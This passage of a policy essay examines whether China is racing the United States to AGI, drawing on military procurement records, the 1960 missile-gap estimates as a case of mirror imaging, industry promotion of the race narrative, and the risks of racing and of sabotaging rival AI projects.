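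There is no serious doubt that the purchases took place. A 2021 study also found, according to CSET's summary of its own work, that fusion was helping the military acquire commercial technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad.

Hundreds of civilian companies and dozens of universities work for the Chinese military, and some of their contracts have clear military uses. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, three of the leading model developers, are not among the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues profile, which make drones, mapping software, simulators and speech systems. Only five of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters they could locate were in Zhejiang, the home province of both DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their data end in 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, and Zhipu's visitors suggest that the situation may have changed since.

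The American labs' work for the military is easier to document. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is more than the known value of all 2,857 Chinese notices. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the American ones are upper limits and the Chinese ones leave out classified work. Even so, an analyst who treated military contracts as proof of a state AGI programme would have a stronger case for the United States than for China.

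The Chinese and American systems are not equivalent. Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. A Chinese company would find it much harder to do that in public. It might also keep quiet about military work that an American company would announce to its investors, so the lack of known military contracts for DeepSeek is weaker evidence that it does no such work than it would be for OpenAI.

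The procurement notices offer little support for the existence of a military AGI programme. The military was asking for help with office work, medical records, translation, command systems and cyber training. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, an account of CSET research, describes systems to track foreign news, predict social unrest and manipulate what adversaries believe. Many projects had short deadlines. The researchers concluded that Beijing was experimenting with the technology it already had and expected small gains to add up, without waiting for a breakthrough. A military that expected AGI to decide the next war would presumably still buy such tools, but it would also need enormous computing power, and these records don't show the Chinese military buying that.

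A secret programme would not appear in public notices. But if the military had its own frontier model, some units would probably request it instead of DeepSeek's. Units might not know about the model or be allowed to use it, so their requests for DeepSeek's are only modest evidence against a secret programme. If the military began paying for a lab's training runs, or if a lab's senior researchers moved to a military institute and stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence of a secret programme.

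## Where American assumptions shape the reading of China

A secret AGI programme would leave few public traces, so analysts who suspect one have to guess at part of what Beijing is doing. Many Americans guess by asking what Washington would do in Beijing's place. Intelligence officers call this mirror imaging, the error of assuming another government thinks and acts like one's own.

Assuming that another government reasons like one's own is often sensible, because governments share many interests, but it goes wrong when they see a problem differently. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley believe that AGI is close, that developers will reach it by using ever more computing power, and that the first country to have it will stay ahead. To someone who believes all this, racing looks like the only sensible policy, and a government that isn't racing must be hiding something. An official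 in Beijing who doubts even one of these beliefs could decide instead to put the same technology into factories.

### How the missile gap happened

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. By December, American intelligence agencies had judged that the Soviet missile programme had a very high priority and might already be a crash effort. They later forecast hundreds of missiles that Moscow did not build. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history for the CIA, explains how this happened.

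The agencies knew that Moscow kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, but they had almost no evidence of missiles ready for use, so they reasoned from industrial capacity. In their estimate completed in February 1960, they based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, predicted even more missiles from 1962 onwards. He believed that Moscow wanted decisive military superiority, not just enough missiles to deter an attack.

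| Date | Launchers in the agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s. The missile was huge and its supercooled fuel could not stay in it for long, so they waited for a smaller successor. American analysts had a rough idea of how many missiles Soviet factories could make, but could not tell from this how many Soviet leaders had decided to build. They assumed Moscow would want as many as it could make, much as American planners might have.

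Mirror imaging was only part of the mistake. CIA analysts also believed a bluff by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs.

American experience also helped to expose the error. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, learned from American contractors what large-scale missile deployment required. They calculated that deploying 500 Soviet missiles would have taken up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they found no sign of either. The comparison was sound because building a launch site takes much the same work in any country, even though governments may want very different numbers of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence, which was hard to rule out because American spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union. Kuiken's assumption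 that China's best AI is "behind the curtain" is hard to disprove for the same reason.

Better evidence ended the dispute over the missile gap. American satellites began returning usable photographs in August 1960. The next spring a Soviet military intelligence colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the gap was a hoax, and that summer's photographs showed launch complexes under construction. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (U.S. State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961).

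In the same estimate, the agencies judged that Moscow had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe, and acknowledged that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had supposed. They also expected Moscow to have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, which proved about right. Americans had overestimated the Soviet ICBM force, which they feared most, and underestimated how much Moscow wanted the medium-range missiles that threatened their allies. It would also have been wrong to conclude in 1961 that Moscow did not care about missiles.

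The *Foreign Policy* article that Minval Politika summarised applies the comparison to AI and warns that Washington could now make a worse mistake by measuring the wrong thing. The two cases differ because American analysts in 1960 did not know how many missiles Moscow had, while today anyone can download and test many of China's best models. The uncertainty now is mostly about Beijing's plans.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

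Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he adds that American companies are the ones racing.

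Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the fullest account of how those companies have used the story. It begins in 2017, when the State Council published its AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

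| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | No rules that would hold back American work on areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded | The defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests |
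| 2025 | OpenAI, in advice to the Trump administration | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep China from building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. They agree there is a race but disagree about what winning would mean, so a policymaker learns very little from the word "race" alone.

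*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that officials and commentators who treat AI as a security matter because of its military uses are the main force behind the narrative. But companies have gained from it too. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies to earlier groups that had privileged access to information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. The armed services around 1960 fit that description. They and other agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes to the missile estimate of August 1960, which, in Parkinson and Potter's judgement, served the short-term interests of the individual services.

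A motive for saying something does not make it false. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, but photographs refuted its forecast, and they would have confirmed it if the missiles had been there. A company's interest is a good reason to check its claims about China, but it is not evidence either way about what Beijing is doing. Chinese officials also have motives for playing down a race, as do Western researchers who want the two governments to cooperate on safety.

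Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim holds up best in the narrow form he gives it. Few people in China publicly say that their country is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. But many describe a broader contest over AI, including the commentators who spoke of a "Sputnik moment" in 2017 and the state security minister, who called AI the main battleground with the United States. Transformer's article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author based much of it on a paper she wrote with him and Transformer's editor.

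He accepts more of the other side's case than his title, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him calling it plausible that AI will one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He disputes the other side's account of what China is doing. Someone who shares his reading of Beijing could still worry that a private Chinese lab might develop such AI first.

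### Talent, electricity and data

Zilan Qian has examined a related habit of treating China's strengths in other areas as signs that it is winning the AI race. On a trip to Washington, she met people who wanted a larger American lead before slowing AI development, and asked them how large it needed to be. Nobody gave a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

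Qian describes six "but China" arguments against regulating the pace of American AI. Three concern the talent, electricity and data that go into AI, and the others concern sales, open models and adoption. She asks whether each of these factors would let China overtake the American frontier during a slowdown.

On talent, analysts usually point to a handful of prominent researchers who have returned to China, such as Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin. But Qian cites research showing that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do and give researchers less computing power for trying new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

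The figure of 87 shows that few established researchers leave, but it excludes people who never went to America. 80,000 Hours points out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. This could matter a great deal over ten years, but it matters much less over the one- or two-year slowdown Qian has in mind.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it. Qian adds that China has less electricity per person, which is a weak point because data centres need spare capacity and quick grid connections, and China does well on both. Her stronger argument is that power can't replace missing chips. Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but the supply of advanced chips and memory still limits what they can train.

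China's surveillance system and huge online platforms are said to give it more data to train on. Qian answers that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so Chinese and American labs train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that training on raw data took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and projected a fall to 7% by late 2026. It expected the share for post-training, in which developers refine a model with specialised data and exercises, to rise from about 5% to 55%. The Chinese industry that supplies such data is still young. These points are convincing for language models but have less bearing on Luong's argument about factories, whose sensor data are not on the web.

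### How far behind Chinese models are

Qian considers whether China could pull ahead, while measurements of existing models show where it stands now. 80,000 Hours found that, on dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Asia Society puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. According to the Indian broadcaster Zee News, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 measured a difference of 2.7% in March and treated the gap as effectively closed.

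Analysts disagree partly because they measure the gap differently. A lag in months is the time since American models first reached the scores that Chinese models get today, whereas a percentage compares scores on the same day. If the best American score rose by 0.4% a month, a gap of 2.7% would be a lag of nearly seven months, so the Stanford and 80,000 Hours figures could describe the same gap. None of these figures covers unreleased models.

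A constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American one when AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of research for whoever has it. In the six months before the Chinese lab has the same AI, the American lab does research that would previously have taken 18 months. The Chinese lab is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has tripled.

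Amadori and colleagues call the belief that a lead in AGI would be decisive the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the leader to pull ahead so fast that it could easily disarm its rivals. Asia Society replies that competitors would copy AGI as they copied the atomic bomb, which only America had for four years. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, published a similar argument that Chinese labs would probably follow closely unless the lead were decisive at once. History supports the sceptics, but it may be a poor guide because no earlier technology could do its own research.

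A small gap between American and Chinese models is also not evidence that Beijing is racing. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up without American help. Chinese labs that stay close by training on the outputs of American models can follow but will struggle to overtake, and an American slowdown would probably slow them too.

### AI 2027 and the hunt for a Manhattan Project

The best-known forecast of a Chinese sprint to AGI is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the story, China's leader has long preferred factories to software, but in the middle of 2026 he decides that he can no longer ignore AGI and nationalises AI research. The best researchers merge into one organisation under a fictional company called DeepCent, and the state sends most of the country's new AI chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station.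 *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a sceptical essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, quotes the reasoning that drives the Americans in the story, which is that if they stop "they will catastrophically lose to China".

That date has passed, and the merger has not happened. DeepSeek, the obvious model for DeepCent, still competes with other labs for staff and chips. The new controls on researchers' travel and on exports of the best models more closely resemble the scenario.

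The forecasters did not assume that Beijing was already racing. In their scenario, China's leader changes his mind only after he sees how far ahead the Americans are. Something like that did happen in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in Beijing. But the officials did not merge China's AI companies, so if American progress can push Beijing into a crash programme, Mythos was not enough to do it.

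American claims about a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI go back at least to Altman's in 2017. The Commission's 2024 proposal for an American equivalent kept the idea in circulation, but nobody has yet produced public evidence of a Chinese project. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as a state effort to build AGI by Silicon Valley's methods would require.

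Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, shares Zhu Songchun's view that AGI will have to be embodied. If Beijing backed their approach, it might spend on robots, simulators and laboratories in many cities and never build a giant cluster. The search for a Chinese Manhattan Project therefore involves mirror imaging, which can lead analysts to imagine a secret site that does not exist or to overlook a Chinese programme because it does not resemble an American one. The most concentrated Chinese effort that analysts have found is for chips, and it is largely in the open.

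### Mistakes in the other direction

Analysts can also exaggerate how different China is. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans treat achieving AGI as a heroic story in which one lab opens a new era, and that he does not see this "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. He may be right about most of it, but Liang Wenfeng, whose lab changed how the world sees Chinese AI, talks much like an American founder. In 2017 the State Council was already asking researchers for systems that would approach or exceed human intelligence.

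China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer interprets this as a sign that Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a decisive weapon. But a government can hold that view and still want the most powerful version of the technology, just as governments that saw nuclear physics as a source of electricity also built bombs.

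The third reading, that China seeks dominance through adoption, may also contain mirror imaging. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that winning means the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology. An official who thinks this way will naturally suspect the same plan behind every Chinese model that a foreign company downloads. Beijing may have such a plan, but the official's suspicion isn't evidence of it.

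Other commentators treat China as America's opposite. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* claims that China can put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States has to pass a bill first. This contrast reflects frustration with Congress more than how the Chinese army works, and it leaves out the obstacles that Kania, Laskai and the Pentagon's own analysts have found.

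The other common mistake is to assume that Beijing's approach will stay as it is. Most of the evidence that China is not racing dates from 2025 or concerns plans that officials wrote then. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the AI Plus programme closely matches how the party imagined AI six years earlier. That suggests the party's thinking has been steady, but also that the programme might not reflect what leaders have learned since. CNAS (2026) saw a potential shift away from open-weight models in the draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Xi will do when a Chinese lab has a model as good as Mythos at hacking. ChinaTalk has suggested that Beijing could let labs release such models freely, restrict them to approved defenders as Anthropic did, or nationalise the labs.

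An analyst who is right about Beijing's aims in 2026 could easily be wrong about them in 2028, because governments can change course quickly. The Biden administration wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but the Trump administration then allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. The Soviet Union went from four ICBM launchers to 91 in two years.

### How a false belief can start a race

If Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is racing, it may speed up its own AI development and tighten its controls. Beijing then sees a real race and joins it, making the belief true. This is a main reason Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of an AI race dangerous.

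A small example shows how much can depend on belief alone. Suppose each government can race or hold back, and values the outcomes as follows, where a higher number means a better outcome for that government.

| Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Both governments would do best if both held back, but holding back alone is the worst result, so each has to judge how likely the other is to race. Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Racing is then the better choice on average only if the chance that the other races is above 50%. A few bad intelligence reports could push one government's estimate above 50%. It would then race, and its rival, now with good evidence of a race, would follow.

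The example depends on both sides preferring shared restraint to winning alone. A government that holds the dominance doctrine would replace the 3 with perhaps 10, since it would value sole possession of superintelligence above anything else. It would race even if its picture of China were corrected. Mirror imaging is therefore most dangerous among officials who would like to avoid a race.

There are several signs of this feedback. In the 1961 missile estimate, American agencies expected Soviet goals to depend increasingly on military developments, including the growing number of protected American missile sites. Chang and colleagues found that Chinese documents turned from cooperation towards self-reliance as Washington restricted chip sales. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls lead China to look for leverage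 elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The Trump administration's AI plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. After it was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for those in China who argue for safety rules.

Most of these reactions were to what Washington did, such as restricting chips or building missiles, rather than to what Americans said. The race story is probably harmful mainly because it makes such measures easier to justify. Some of them could be justified without it. A chip control that slows the Chinese military may be worth having even if it also makes Beijing more determined to do without American chips.

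### The three dangers of racing

In October 2026, the political scientist Rendall and two co-authors described the dangers of an AI race. The first is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win. The second is war. A race would encourage armed forces to automate decisions, perhaps even about nuclear weapons, and leave each side unsure how strong the other was. It could also make a government fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and governments with that fear have sometimes attacked first.

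The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. Developing AGI is faster without safety work, so racing governments would be tempted to skip it. Secrecy would make public debate and joint research harder. Rendall and colleagues also answer the best argument for racing, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. He thought a healthy American lead would allow time to solve safety problems. They reply that Washington would have to choose to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

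Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is clearly racing yet, "at any rate in public". This judgement is sensible but adds little to the evidence on China, because they rely on ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, Ó hÉigeartaigh and similar commentary. They also say that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not appeared. Beijing's draft export controls, released the same month, weaken that point somewhat. They add that Washington has not consistently behaved like a racer either, citing its loosening of controls on Nvidia chips.

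### What each mistake would cost

If Washington wrongly believes it is in a race with China, it may take risks with safety, miss chances to negotiate and provoke the programme it fears. Failing to recognise a real race could leave it facing a rival with a large and perhaps lasting advantage. Which mistake is worse depends on how Washington acts on its belief, with sabotage the most extreme response.

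In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that rivals should sabotage any government's bid for sole control of superintelligence, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter governments from trying, somewhat as nuclear weapons deter nuclear attack. They therefore opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which China might sabotage. Weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War".

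The proposal works only if governments can recognise a dangerous project, which would be very hard in China. From a satellite, a data centre that trains a frontier model may look much like one that answers questions for hospitals, or like the Zhengzhou cluster, which is officially for science. Chinese labs also do some of their most advanced training on chips in other countries, so attacking a Chinese project could mean attacking Malaysia.

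A government can calculate how sure it would need to be that a project is dangerous before sabotaging it. Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous, *L* the harm that sabotage would prevent if it is, and *F* the harm that sabotage would cause if it isn't. Sabotage is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, the government needs to be more than 50% sure. If *L* is four times *F*, the threshold falls to 20%. But if sabotage then works only half the time, its expected benefit halves and the threshold rises to 33%.

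A weak suspicion is enough to justify a minor measure that Washington can reverse, such as collecting more intelligence, because little harm is done if the suspicion is wrong. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war, so no phrase in a five-year plan could come close to justifying one. Even people who put a very high value on stopping a Chinese superintelligence would need evidence like the satellite photographs of 1961.

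Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go that far. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless data centres. But the researchers think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that the other side's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

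A Chinese analyst who applied the logic of *Superintelligence Strategy* to public evidence alone would find a much stronger case for sabotaging an American project than an American analyst could make for sabotaging a Chinese one. American companies say openly that they are building superintelligence, a commission created by Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and the Pentagon has signed contracts with the leading labs.
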